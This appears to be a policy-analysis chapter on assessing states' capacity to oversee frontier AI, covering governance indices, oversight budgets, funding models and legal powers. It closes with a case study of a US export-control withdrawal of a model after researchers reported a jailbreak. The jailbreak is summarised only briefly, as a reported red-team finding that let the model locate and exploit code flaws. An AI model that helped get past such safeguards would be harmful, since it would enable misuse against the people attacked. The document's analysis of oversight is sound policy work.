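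Critics have also questioned whether the six indicators measure six different things. Laura Langbein and Stephen Knack's 2010 article, subtitled *Six, One, or None?*, found that they largely reflected a single broad concept. Melissa Thomas argued in the same year that the Bank had not shown that the indicators measured what their names implied. The Bank responds that the dimensions are conceptually distinct but related in practice, and its advisory committee endorsed keeping all six. The revision nevertheless increased the overlap between them. The World Economic Forum's question on property rights now counts towards both Regulatory Quality and Rule of Law, as do several questions on intellectual property. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that such double use mechanically raises the correlation between indicators, and give shared sources as one reason for not merging the six into one score.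 An analyst should therefore not present high scores on Regulatory Quality and Rule of Law as independent reasons for confidence.

Outsiders can check only part of the calculation. *Reproducibility Package for The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Romano, Loayza and colleagues, 2026) supplies the code and most of the data, but users have to buy the commercial providers' data. Three of the seven representative providers for Regulatory Quality are commercial. The World Bank publishes only an average for each dimension from these providers, so a reader can see the Economist Intelligence Unit's overall rating of a country's regulation but not its rating of the country's price controls.

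The World Bank does not recommend its governance indicators for the kind of decision an AI overseer has to make. Its *What are the WGI?* calls them useful for a first look across countries but "often too coarse" to guide specific reforms. The indicators also change slowly. Between 2004 and 2024, only about 7% of economies improved significantly, and about 6% declined significantly. Halving or doubling the staff who test AI models for the American government would have no visible effect on the country's score.

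### Indicators of formal practice

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, publishes the Indicators of Regulatory Policy and Governance, which record what procedures a government has adopted. Officials fill in a questionnaire and OECD staff check the answers. The indicators cover three practices: consulting the people a rule would affect, assessing its likely consequences before adopting it, and reviewing it afterwards. Each practice gets a score from 0 to 4, with up to one point each for the method used, how systematically the government applies it, how open the process is, and whether anyone checks its quality.

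These scores can establish facts that perceptions cannot, such as whether ministries must publish an assessment before they propose a law. But they cover how governments write rules, and are of little use for judging whether officials can enforce them. A country can score well by assessing every proposal carefully and still have no rule on frontier AI. Careful procedure may even delay such a rule, because consultation and impact assessment take months, and developers may release several models in that time.

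A second set of OECD indicators is more relevant to AI oversight. It rates the regulators of particular industries, including energy, communications and railways, from 0 (best) to 6 on independence, accountability and scope of action. The questions cover, for example, whether ministers can give the regulator instructions, whether its head can move straight to a job at a company it regulated, and whether it can impose penalties. The data include no AI oversight body, but an analyst could apply most of the questions to one in an afternoon. AISI, for instance, would score poorly on scope of action because it cannot fine anyone.

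Measures of a regulator's formal legal independence don't show whether it is independent in practice. A minister with no legal right to instruct a regulator can still put pressure on its head in private. Perception data might capture this if enough people knew about it. When legal and perception-based indicators disagree about a country, the disagreement is worth investigating before either score is used.

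### Indices about AI

Several organisations now publish AI rankings of countries. Readers can judge a ranking's relevance by looking for an item that would change if a government gained or lost the power to inspect a frontier model or stop its release.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) published its AI Preparedness Index in 2024 to show which economies were ready to benefit from AI. Its measures are reasonable for that purpose, but none specifically covers a state's capacity to regulate frontier AI. The index ranks 174 economies, with Singapore first, and has four parts: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The regulation and ethics part covers how well a country's laws adapt to digital business models and whether its government is effective in general, which the IMF assesses using the Worldwide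 Governance Indicators.

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which rates how ready governments are to use AI in public services. Its 2024 edition scored 188 governments on 40 indicators, in three groups covering government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The United States came first, helped by the strength of its technology companies. A large AI industry raises a country's score, but it also gives regulators more to oversee. The government group included the World Bank's Regulatory Quality and Government Effectiveness scores, along with whether the country has an AI strategy, a data protection law and a set of ethical principles. Oxford Insights reorganised the index in 2025, so a change in a country's rank between the 2024 and 2025 editions may come from the new method.

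Because these indices share source data, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears. If Singapore does well on Regulatory Quality, the IMF index and the Oxford Insights index, part of that agreement comes from using the same survey answers three times. The World Bank avoids this problem in its own work by excluding sources that compile other indicators, such as Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index. The same rule would exclude most AI rankings.

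The Global Index on Responsible AI, which the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa first published in 2024, is more relevant to frontier AI regulation. Researchers in 138 countries collected evidence on 19 topics, including human oversight, impact assessment, safety and reliability, and access to remedies. For each topic, they looked at government frameworks, government actions, and the work of universities, companies and civil society groups. This evidence shows whether a country has a policy on AI safety and whether anyone is acting on it. However, the index is mainly about human rights and the use of AI in society. A country could score well by protecting people from unfair automated decisions even if it had nobody who could test whether a model would help someone build weapons.

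The AGILE Index, from a group of Chinese research institutes led by Yi Zeng, covered 40 countries in its 2025 edition. It compares a country's level of AI development with its governance environment, its governance instruments (including strategies, governing bodies, standards and laws) and their effectiveness. Counting instruments shows what exists, but a law that lets an inspector enter a developer's premises and a law that sets up an advisory council both count as legislation. The OECD.AI Index is structured around the OECD's AI Principles, whose wide agenda includes research funding, skills and international cooperation, so supervision of frontier developers can be only a small part of the total.

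An analyst can still use these indices by looking at the individual items instead of the totals. For example, the Global Index on Responsible AI's evidence on safety and reliability may point to a law or an official body that a search in English would miss.

### Two tests of prediction

Even an index that covers the right subject may fail to predict what a state does in an emergency. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, with the Economist Intelligence Unit, published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100 and Britain second with 77.9. Within months both were struggling to contain COVID-19, and both went on to record heavy death tolls.

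Two countries are weak evidence, because an index can be right on average and still be wrong about the countries it ranks highest. A much broader study by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, published in *The Lancet* in 2022, covered 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. It adjusted for differences that governments could not quickly change, such as the age of the population. Preparedness indices, including this one, had no meaningful association with infection rates or with the proportion of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower in countries where people trusted the government and one another, and in countries with less corruption.

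Other studies did find that state capacity mattered. Li-Lin Liang and colleagues compared 169 countries in 2020 and found fewer recorded Covid-19 deaths where the World Bank's Government Effectiveness score was higher, after allowing for testing, hospital beds and the age of the population. Weak states probably missed more deaths, so the true relationship may have been stronger than the measured one. But the study covered only the first months of the pandemic, when much depended on where the virus had happened to arrive.

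How well the Global Health Security Index appears to perform also depends on the outcome chosen. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues reported in 2023 that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, once the comparison allowed for age and under-reporting. Some of these researchers had worked on the index, but their objection to using official death counts is fair. The studies suggest that general effectiveness probably helped somewhat, and that preparedness scores were a poor guide to how a particular government would perform. The index could record that the United States had laboratories and plans, but not whether political leaders would follow the plans or whether the public would cooperate.

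The financial crisis of 2008 is a closer parallel to frontier AI, because it began with private companies whose risks regulators did not understand. In 2007 the United States, Britain, Ireland and Iceland all scored far above the world average on Regulatory Quality. In October 2008 Iceland's three largest banks failed within days of each other, and the other three countries had to rescue major banks. QoG's *Regulatory Quality, Estimate*, an entry in a University of Gothenburg data catalogue, preserves an older definition of the indicator that lists "inadequate bank supervision" among the faults it is meant to capture. The people supplying the ratings evidently did not see that fault in these four countries before the crisis.

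In a more systematic search for early warnings, Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel tested more than 60 possible causes of the 2008 financial crisis across 107 countries. They could not link most of the commonly suspected causes to how badly each country suffered. In 2011, Domenico Giannone, Michele Lenza and Lucrezia Reichlin found that countries with more liberal regulation of credit markets, which many ratings counted as better regulation, had weaker growth in 2008 and 2009.

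This does not prove that good scores caused bad outcomes, because countries with highly rated, liberal regulation also tended to have large financial industries with close international ties, and so had more to lose when those industries failed. Any test of AI oversight would have the same problem. Most frontier developers are based in the United States, and a disaster caused by one of them there would make the country's record look worse than that of a state with weaker institutions and no developers. A fair comparison would need states with similar exposure, and there are very few. The ratings also depended on what outsiders could see, which before the crisis was rising profits and few failures. Similarly, an AI developer that has not yet had a serious accident looks much the same from outside whether its regulator is competent or has been lucky.

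## Assessing fiscal capacity: paying for oversight

Fiscal capacity is the easiest dimension to assess, because governments publish their budgets, and it has the most developed theory. But the usual measure, tax revenue, is of little use for comparing the states where frontier developers are based. An analyst learns much more from what those states spend on oversight and who provides the money.

### Taxation as a measure of capacity

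Scholars treat taxation as the core of state capacity partly because revenue pays for everything else a state does, and partly because collecting it requires records, trusted officials and enforcement, which other tasks also need. Income tax is the hardest common tax to collect because officials must find out what each person earns. Dincecco and Wang (2022), in *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy*, therefore measure the fiscal capacity of modern states by income tax's share of tax revenue.

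There is a long-running debate over whether governments that collect little tax are unable or unwilling to collect more. The question hardly arose for most of history, because most governments lacked the ability, but it matters a great deal for rich countries now. Taxes amount to about a quarter of GDP in the United States and more than two-fifths in France. The gap mainly reflects what legislators have chosen to levy, so it is poor evidence that French tax authorities are more capable.

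### Why states invest in capacity

Besley and Persson (2009), in *The Origins of State Capacity*, treat the ability to tax as something a government must invest in beforehand, and ask when it would choose to. Economists had previously assumed that a government could collect whatever taxes it set. Their model has two periods and two groups of citizens, one of which holds power in each period. In the first period, the ruling group sets taxes, spends the revenue and invests in capacity. In the second, whichever group holds power uses the capacity the first government built.

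The government can invest in fiscal capacity and legal capacity. Fiscal capacity, τ, is the highest tax rate it can collect. People can earn a fraction 1 − τ of their income informally, so a rate above τ would drive them to hide that income from the tax office. Spending on tax administration and monitoring raises τ. Legal capacity, π, is the highest level of protection the state can give to property rights, which in the model is the probability that a lender can seize the collateral of a borrower who defaults. Spending on courts, judges and property registers raises π. Better protection lets people with good projects borrow more, which raises national income.

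The first government's budget is

tax revenue = g₁ + L(π₂ − π₁) + F(τ₂ − τ₁),

where g₁ is spending on public goods and the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the periods. L and F are the costs of adding legal and fiscal capacity, and each extra unit costs more than the last. Whatever the government invests, it cannot spend on public goods or give to its supporters today.

Whether the investment is worthwhile depends on what future revenue will buy. One unit of public goods is worth α to everyone, and α is high in a war, when the public good is defence. The ruling group must invest before it knows the second period's value, α₂. It gives its own members' welfare a weight ρ_own, which is above 1, and the other group's a weight ρ_other, which is below 1. If α₂ turns out to be at least ρ_own, the second government spends its revenue on public goods. Otherwise it taxes its rivals as heavily as it can and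 gives the money to its own side. For the group in power today, an extra unit of future revenue is therefore worth

λ₂ = (1 − H) × E(α₂ | α₂ ≥ ρ_own) + H × (γ − ω) × (ρ_own − ρ_other).

H is the probability that α₂ falls below ρ_own, and E(α₂ | α₂ ≥ ρ_own) is the average value of public goods in the cases where the government provides them. γ is the group's chance of holding power in the second period, and ω is its economic weight, which determines how much of any tax it would pay. The first half of the formula is the expected benefit from public goods, and the second half is what the group expects to gain or lose from redistribution.

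The government keeps investing until the benefit of one more unit equals its cost:

fiscal: λ₂ × y₂(π₂) = λ₁ × F′(τ₂ − τ₁)

legal: (ρ_J + τ₂ × λ₂) × G = λ₁ × L′(π₂ − π₁)

Here y₂ is second-period national income, which depends on legal capacity, and G is the extra national income from one more unit of legal capacity. The group values an extra unit of private income at ρ_J and a unit of public money today at λ₁. F′ and L′ are the costs of the last unit added.

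These two conditions show why fiscal and legal capacity reinforce each other. Greater legal capacity makes the economy larger, which raises y₂ in the fiscal condition, so each additional point of tax brings in more. Fiscal capacity, τ₂, appears in the legal condition because a state that taxes well collects more of the income that better courts create. Both effects require λ₂ to be positive.

A numerical example shows how the threat of war and political stability affect investment in tax collection. Let ρ_own be 1.5, ρ_other 0.5 and ω 0.5, and suppose that public goods are worth 3 in a war and nothing in peace. If there is a 20% chance of war and the group in power has a 30% chance of keeping it, λ₂ is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (0.3 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.44. Doubling the chance of war raises λ₂ to 1.08. Keeping the chance of war at 20% but raising the chance of staying in power to 70% gives 0.76. If the chance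 of war is only 5% and the chance of keeping power is 30%, λ₂ is −0.04, and the group invests nothing in tax collection because it expects its rivals to use the system against it. Expecting a war encourages investment, but a war already under way discourages it by raising λ₁, the value of money today.

Besley and Persson illustrate the effect of stability with England after 1688. Taxes rose from 16% to 20% of GDP while the Whig party dominated Parliament from 1715 to 1759. By 1803 to 1812, during the wars with Napoleon, Britain collected 36%. In data for 103 countries, those that had spent more of the years between 1816 and 1975 in external wars later collected more tax as a share of GDP and relied less on tariffs. In similar samples, such countries also had more private lending, which Besley and Persson use as a sign of legal capacity. They do not claim that war caused either outcome. Some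 of the correlations weaken when they compare countries only within the same region, and the data omit states that lost their wars and disappeared.

### What carries over to AI

In this model, protection from an AI catastrophe resembles defence because it would benefit the government's supporters and opponents alike. The model therefore predicts that governments will pay for oversight when they expect serious danger and expect the benefits to outlast a change of power. Britain's funding package of October 2026 is consistent with this prediction. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) describes about £600 million, largely for defence against health and security threats from AI. However, one case is not enough to test the model, and a government that perceives a foreign threat may spend on building AI faster.

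The link between fiscal and legal capacity applies less well to AI regulation, because it depends on defining legal capacity narrowly as the enforcement of private contracts, which enlarges the economy that the state taxes. A power to stop the release of an AI model would not enlarge the economy, and could reduce tax receipts by delaying a profitable product. The framework gives no reason to expect that a state which funds AI testing generously will also acquire the power to act on the results. Britain, for example, has funded testing generously without acquiring that power.

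Besley and Persson also assume that capacity never wears out, but say that a fuller model should drop this assumption. The assumption is especially doubtful for a small testing body, which loses knowledge when its staff leave. Even a strong tax system needs maintenance. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026) describes a proposal that would cut funding for tax enforcement, technical standards and cybersecurity and increase it for AI.

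The larger difficulty is that every state with an important frontier developer can already tax heavily, so revenue does little to distinguish them. The US federal government collects a little over $5 trillion a year and the British government about £1.2 trillion. The US government gives CAISI (the earlier name for CAISSI, used in the budget documents) about $2 of every $1 million it collects, while Britain gives AISI about £55 of every £1 million. Britain's share is roughly 25 times larger, although its revenue is much smaller.

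### The oversight budgets

NIST (2026) gives CAISI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year as $11.0 million and the administration's request for 2027 as $28.0 million. Both are tiny parts of NIST's budget. Congress raised NIST's total funding from $1,157 million in 2025 to $1,847 million in 2026, but the increase does not show growing support for technical oversight. $663 million of the 2026 total went to local projects chosen by members of Congress, and funding for NIST's laboratories fell slightly.

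The wording of an appropriation also affects how secure the money is. According to Federal Budget IQ, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement in 2026, of which "up to" $10 million was for CAISI. This set a minimum for the total but only a maximum for CAISI, so NIST could have given the center less than $10 million and still complied.

Only part of the proposed $17 million increase would pay for examining American developers. NIST's aims for the money include promoting American AI abroad and "marketplace dominance", as well as testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats and analysing Chinese models. Congress also has to approve the increase first. The 2027 fiscal year began on 1 October 2026, but on 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still drafting the bill that funds the Commerce Department. Congress usually covers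 such delays with a stopgap law, which normally holds agencies to the previous year's rate of spending and prevents them from starting new work. A body that expects to grow by a factor of two and a half would then go a few months without its new staff and computers.

Some members of Congress want to go much further. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) describes a draft bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, that would authorise $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029, though Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in the same month to establish the center in law. That would make its existence more secure than its funding, because abolishing it would require another law. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also told Congress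 in January that the center could use more resources, according to FedScoop (2026). Money is available for AI. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) describes a pledge that, even spread over ten years, would provide about 45 times the center's 2026 budget every year.

Britain plans further ahead, and in October 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, then responsible for AISI, set out the institute's budget to 2030. It allocated £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, to maintain AISI's existing operations (DSIT, 2025). With inflation at 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26, a real-terms cut of 16% from the £66 million budget. A multi-year plan can thus protect a body from sudden cuts and still reduce its real budget while the number of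 AI models grows.

The government changed course a year later, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI. If the government spreads this evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year.

The EU's AI Office is harder to assess because it is part of a Commission department, which pays for its staff and much of its work. The figure usually given for the office is €46.5 million, which the Commission moved from other programmes when it created the office in 2024. That figure overstates what is available for supervising developers, because the office also promotes AI research and the industrial use of AI. In 2025 the Commission offered roughly €9 million specifically for outside experts to help it assess dangerous capabilities in general-purpose models.

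### Comparing budgets with developers' spending

A single developer spends far more than all three bodies. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025. At that rate it would spend $13.4 billion a year, and its spending has almost certainly risen since. The table divides the $13.4 billion by each body's budget, using exchange rates of $1.33 to the pound, which Reuters' figures imply, and an assumed $1.16 to the euro.

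| Budget | Amount | In dollars | OpenAI's spending per dollar of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 | $11.0 million | $11 million | about $1,220 |
| CAISI, 2027 request | $28.0 million | $28 million | about $480 |
| AISI, 2025/26 | £66 million | $88 million | about $150 |
| EU AI Office, initial funding | €46.5 million | $54 million | about $250 |

CAISI's 2026 budget and the initial funding for AISI and the AI Office add up to $153 million, about 1.1% of what OpenAI alone was spending. Including Google's and Anthropic's spending would make the gap much wider.

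These ratios are a weak measure of whether oversight is adequate. Checking a model costs far less than building one. A developer pays for failed experiments, huge training runs and the researchers who design them, while an evaluator starts with the finished product. Governments likewise spend less on inspecting aircraft than manufacturers spend on designing them. The ratio can also change for irrelevant reasons. If OpenAI doubled its spending and released the same number of models, CAISI's ratio would become twice as bad, although its workload might hardly change.

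The budgets also exclude some of the resources available for oversight. When Britain launched AISI in 2023, it promised the institute priority access to national supercomputers, which are funded from another budget. American intelligence agencies and the Energy Department's laboratories can test models with their own money. Developers pay for much of the testing, and a regulator that can rely on their results needs to repeat only some of it.

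But checking may not stay cheap. Evaluators may have to retrain a model on specialised material, or let it work for days on a long task, many times over to find its most dangerous capabilities. Confirming how a developer trained a model could require an amount of computing closer to that used in the original training. Renting 1,000 advanced AI chips for a year at an illustrative price of $2.50 an hour each would cost 1,000 × 8,760 × $2.50, or about $22 million, twice CAISI's budget for 2026.

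A better approach is to estimate the cost of oversight itself. Suppose, for illustration, that developers release 20 important models a year and that examining each one thoroughly costs $1.5 million in staff time and computing. The total is $30 million a year, which AISI could afford but CAISI could not, even with the increase it has requested. Analysts can then debate the two inputs, which is more productive than debating whether 1 to 150 is a good ratio. Some writers argue that the possible losses from advanced AI would justify almost any spending on preparation, but they still need to know what an extra $1 million would buy.

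The best check on such an estimate is what a budget has paid for in practice. DSIT reports that by 2026 AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models and employed more than 100 technical staff. Its 2025/26 budget comes to at most £660,000 per technical employee. Even if AISI has to pay high salaries to compete with developers for staff, that leaves considerable money for computing, outside research and other employees. At the same rate, CAISI's $11 million would support about a dozen technical staff.

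### Who pays, and what it does to independence

All three bodies depend mainly on general taxation. An appropriation keeps an overseer financially independent of the companies it examines, but not of politicians. A legislature can reward or punish the overseer through its budget without passing a law about AI, and a company that dislikes an investigation can lobby for a smaller budget. Such pressure is easy to apply when the budget is voted on annually and harder under a multi-year plan, although a determined government can always rewrite its plan.

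Many regulators instead charge the industry they regulate. Under a 1992 law, companies that want to sell a new drug in the United States pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). These fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's drug reviews. The fee for an application with clinical data is more than $4 million, so three applications bring in more than CAISI's budget for 2026. The money allowed the FDA to hire reviewers and clear a long backlog.

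Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates targets with the industry, including deadlines for the agency's decisions. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to run into serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, the harm came from the deadlines rather than the source of the money, and a law on AI fees could avoid it by letting the regulator set its own timetable.

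Financial regulation offers both a better model and a worse one. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority raises its whole budget, more than £700 million a year, from compulsory levies. It supervises tens of thousands of firms, so it depends little on any one of them, and a firm cannot escape the levy by choosing another regulator. The American Office of Thrift Supervision had neither protection. It was funded by the savings banks it supervised, and a bank could move to another regulator by changing its legal form. One bank, Washington Mutual, supplied between 12% and 15% of its revenue. The office was slow to act on the bank's risky mortgages. Washington Mutual became the largest bank failure in American history in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office.

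Frontier AI looks more like the second case. If five developers shared the cost of an oversight body equally, each would provide 20% of the body's income, a larger share than Washington Mutual provided. The danger is greatest if a developer can stop paying by leaving the jurisdiction or withdrawing its models. A legislature can reduce this danger by fixing the body's budget first, then dividing the cost among the developers and covering any shortfall with public money, so that the regulator loses no income when a company leaves. The sums would be small for the companies. A charge of 0.1% on OpenAI's research spending would raise $13.4 million, more than CAISI received in 2026.

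A regulator funded by fees can still depend on politicians for its budget. The US Securities and Exchange Commission collects enough in fees on share trading to offset its costs, but Congress decides each year how much it may spend.

Few AI laws charge developers for supervision. The EU AI Act as passed in 2024 makes developers of general-purpose models pay for their own testing but sets no general fee for supervising them. New York's RAISE Act places oversight of large frontier developers in the state's Department of Financial Services and lets the department recover the cost from them, much as it already charges banks and insurers for their supervision.

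The EU's Digital Services Act shows how much the fee formula matters. It lets the Commission charge very large online platforms and search engines for their supervision, up to 0.05% of each provider's worldwide annual profit. Loss-making companies pay nothing, however much work they create, and Meta complained that profitable companies had to cover their share. A similar cap would work poorly for frontier AI, because some developers have lost billions of dollars a year while building the most capable models. A fee based on computing spending would reach them. Charging fees also requires some legal capacity. In 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the decisions setting Meta's and TikTok's fees under the Act because the Commission had adopted its calculation method through the wrong procedure.

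Developers can also contribute in kind. HM Treasury's October package includes up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, which a new public biosecurity laboratory can use to run their models. At the listed price, that is up to twice the £100 million the government is putting into the laboratory, although the credits presumably cost the companies less to provide. The laboratory's job is to detect biological threats, not to supervise its donors. Donated credits would be more of a problem for an oversight body, because a company could limit how thoroughly officials tested its model by limiting the credits. Legally requiring companies to provide free access would save the state just as much money without giving them that control.

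## Assessing legal capacity: authority to demand, stop and punish

A state can be very good at protecting contracts and property, which is legal capacity in the economists' narrow sense, and still have no authority over AI developers. In the World Bank's Doing Business survey, which ended in 2021, a standard commercial lawsuit took about 160 days in Singapore and about 440 in the United States, but those times have no bearing on whether an official could demand the results of a model's safety tests.

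Strong property rights can even help a developer resist such a demand. It can claim that its test records and its model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, are trade secrets, and a good court will take the claim seriously. But good courts also make companies more likely to obey orders they dislike, because companies expect judges to enforce valid orders and strike down invalid ones. The narrow measures are therefore some guide to whether a power over developers would work once a legislature had created it, but an analyst has to read the law to find out whether the power exists.

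### Five powers

An analyst can assess most of the legal authority officials need by asking whether they can obtain information that a developer would rather keep, test a model themselves, delay or forbid its release, order the developer to correct a fault, and punish a refusal. A power that depends on the developer's consent should be counted as missing. For each of the other powers officials hold, the analyst should note which event triggers it, who can challenge its use, and whether anyone has used it.

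| Power | European Union | California, New York and Illinois | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain information | The Commission can demand documents | Developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | No duty specific to frontier AI; the Federal Trade Commission can demand documents when it investigates unfair or deceptive practices |
| Test a model | The Commission can evaluate it, with access to source code if necessary | No official testing; Illinois requires yearly independent audits from 2028 | Only with the developer's consent |
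| Delay or forbid release | No approval before release, but the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None | No licensing; export controls can restrict access by foreigners |
| Order correction | The Commission can require a developer to comply or reduce a risk | No specific power to order changes to a model | Only through negotiation |
| Punish | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation in California, and for a first violation in New York | Penalties under export-control and consumer-protection law |

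California's SB 53 applies from January 2026, and the EU's enforcement powers apply from August 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

EU law lets officials act on the model itself, while the American state laws mostly let them act on documents. A developer in California must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but it sets most of the plan's thresholds itself, so the state is largely enforcing the company's own commitments. New York's legislature tried to go further in 2025, passing a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the ban's removal.

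The European Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has given it serious and substantiated grounds for concern, and it may first hold a dialogue with the developer. Developers do not need approval before releasing a model, so a dangerous one could be in use for weeks before the Commission acted, depending on how quickly its evaluators worked.

### Fines against revenue

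New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of these developers and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion.

The EU's two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, because 3% of that is €15 million. Below that level the fixed sum is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 million could in principle owe 30% of its turnover. The table compares the maximum fines at the exchange rate assumed earlier, $1.16 to the euro.

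| Developer's annual revenue | New York, first violation | EU maximum |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1 million (0.2%) | $17.4 million (3.5%) |
| $5 billion | $1 million (0.02%) | $150 million (3%) |
| $20 billion | $1 million (0.005%) | $600 million (3%) |

Even the EU's fines may be too small to stop a release. By Lindvall and Teorell's logic, a threat works only if the expected punishment exceeds what the company gains by refusing. Suppose the $20 billion developer would gain $1 billion by releasing a model a month early instead of finishing its safety work. Even a certain fine of $600 million would leave it $400 million ahead. New York can charge $3 million for each repeat offence, so it would have to prove more than 300 violations to match the gain. Bad publicity and lost customers add to the company's losses, but officials don't control them. The EU's power to withdraw a model matters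 more than its fines because withdrawal takes away the gain.

Under American export-control law, by contrast, the civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, which a company cannot serve on an executive's behalf. If a company gains no more than the transaction's value, a fine of twice that value deters it, whatever its size, when it thinks it has more than an even chance of being caught. Congress wrote these penalties with weapons and sensitive technology in mind, but in June 2026 the government threatened an AI developer with them.

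### The withdrawal of Claude Fable

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use this process to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) bars anyone from treating this part of the order as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance.

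A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help with hacking. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story published in Dawn. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards, and their report reached the government.

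At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

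Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. News Times (2026), reprinting a Bloomberg story, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts can be true if he named a legal category of risk but not the facts behind it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the letter in roughly this way.

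In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official gave a fuller version of the government's case, blaming Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and claiming that the company had lost the administration's trust. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic that Fable would be the first test of the new executive order, and administration officials believed the jailbreak opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler, when pressed on who had done the analysis, pointed to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

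Anthropic's account differs on almost every point. The company said on the day that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but some outsiders agreed. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it and called the government's response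 "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos again but reserved the right to adjust the controls, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after 18 days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also rejected more harmless requests than before.

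Anthropic also committed to giving government officials early access to important models and their safeguards, reporting serious jailbreaks quickly, and supplying staff and computing power for government testing. The executive order had made such cooperation voluntary, but an 18-day stoppage led Anthropic to agree to much of it.

### An improvised power

Mann's distinction between despotic and infrastructural power fits this episode well. An official sent a private letter that stopped a product used by a very large number of people, on a few hours' notice and without published evidence or a hearing. Kessler said that such letters, unlike export licences, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The 2018 export-control statute also exempts these decisions from most of the ordinary law on public comment and judicial review.

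The power was not purely despotic, since Lutnick cited a statute and Anthropic could in principle have fought the order in court. But the statute was a poor fit. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert quoted by Reuters said Commerce had never used this power before. The second lets the department require a licence where an item might reach foreign military intelligence.

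Both grounds require an export, but customers use Fable over the internet and the model stays on servers run by Anthropic or its cloud providers. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such remote access was not an export, and the advice was still on its website. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked the power. The rule on military intelligence also applies to particular countries, while the letter covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown does accept that the reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern.

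An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The case may never resolve the question, because withdrawing an order usually removes the reason for a lawsuit against it.

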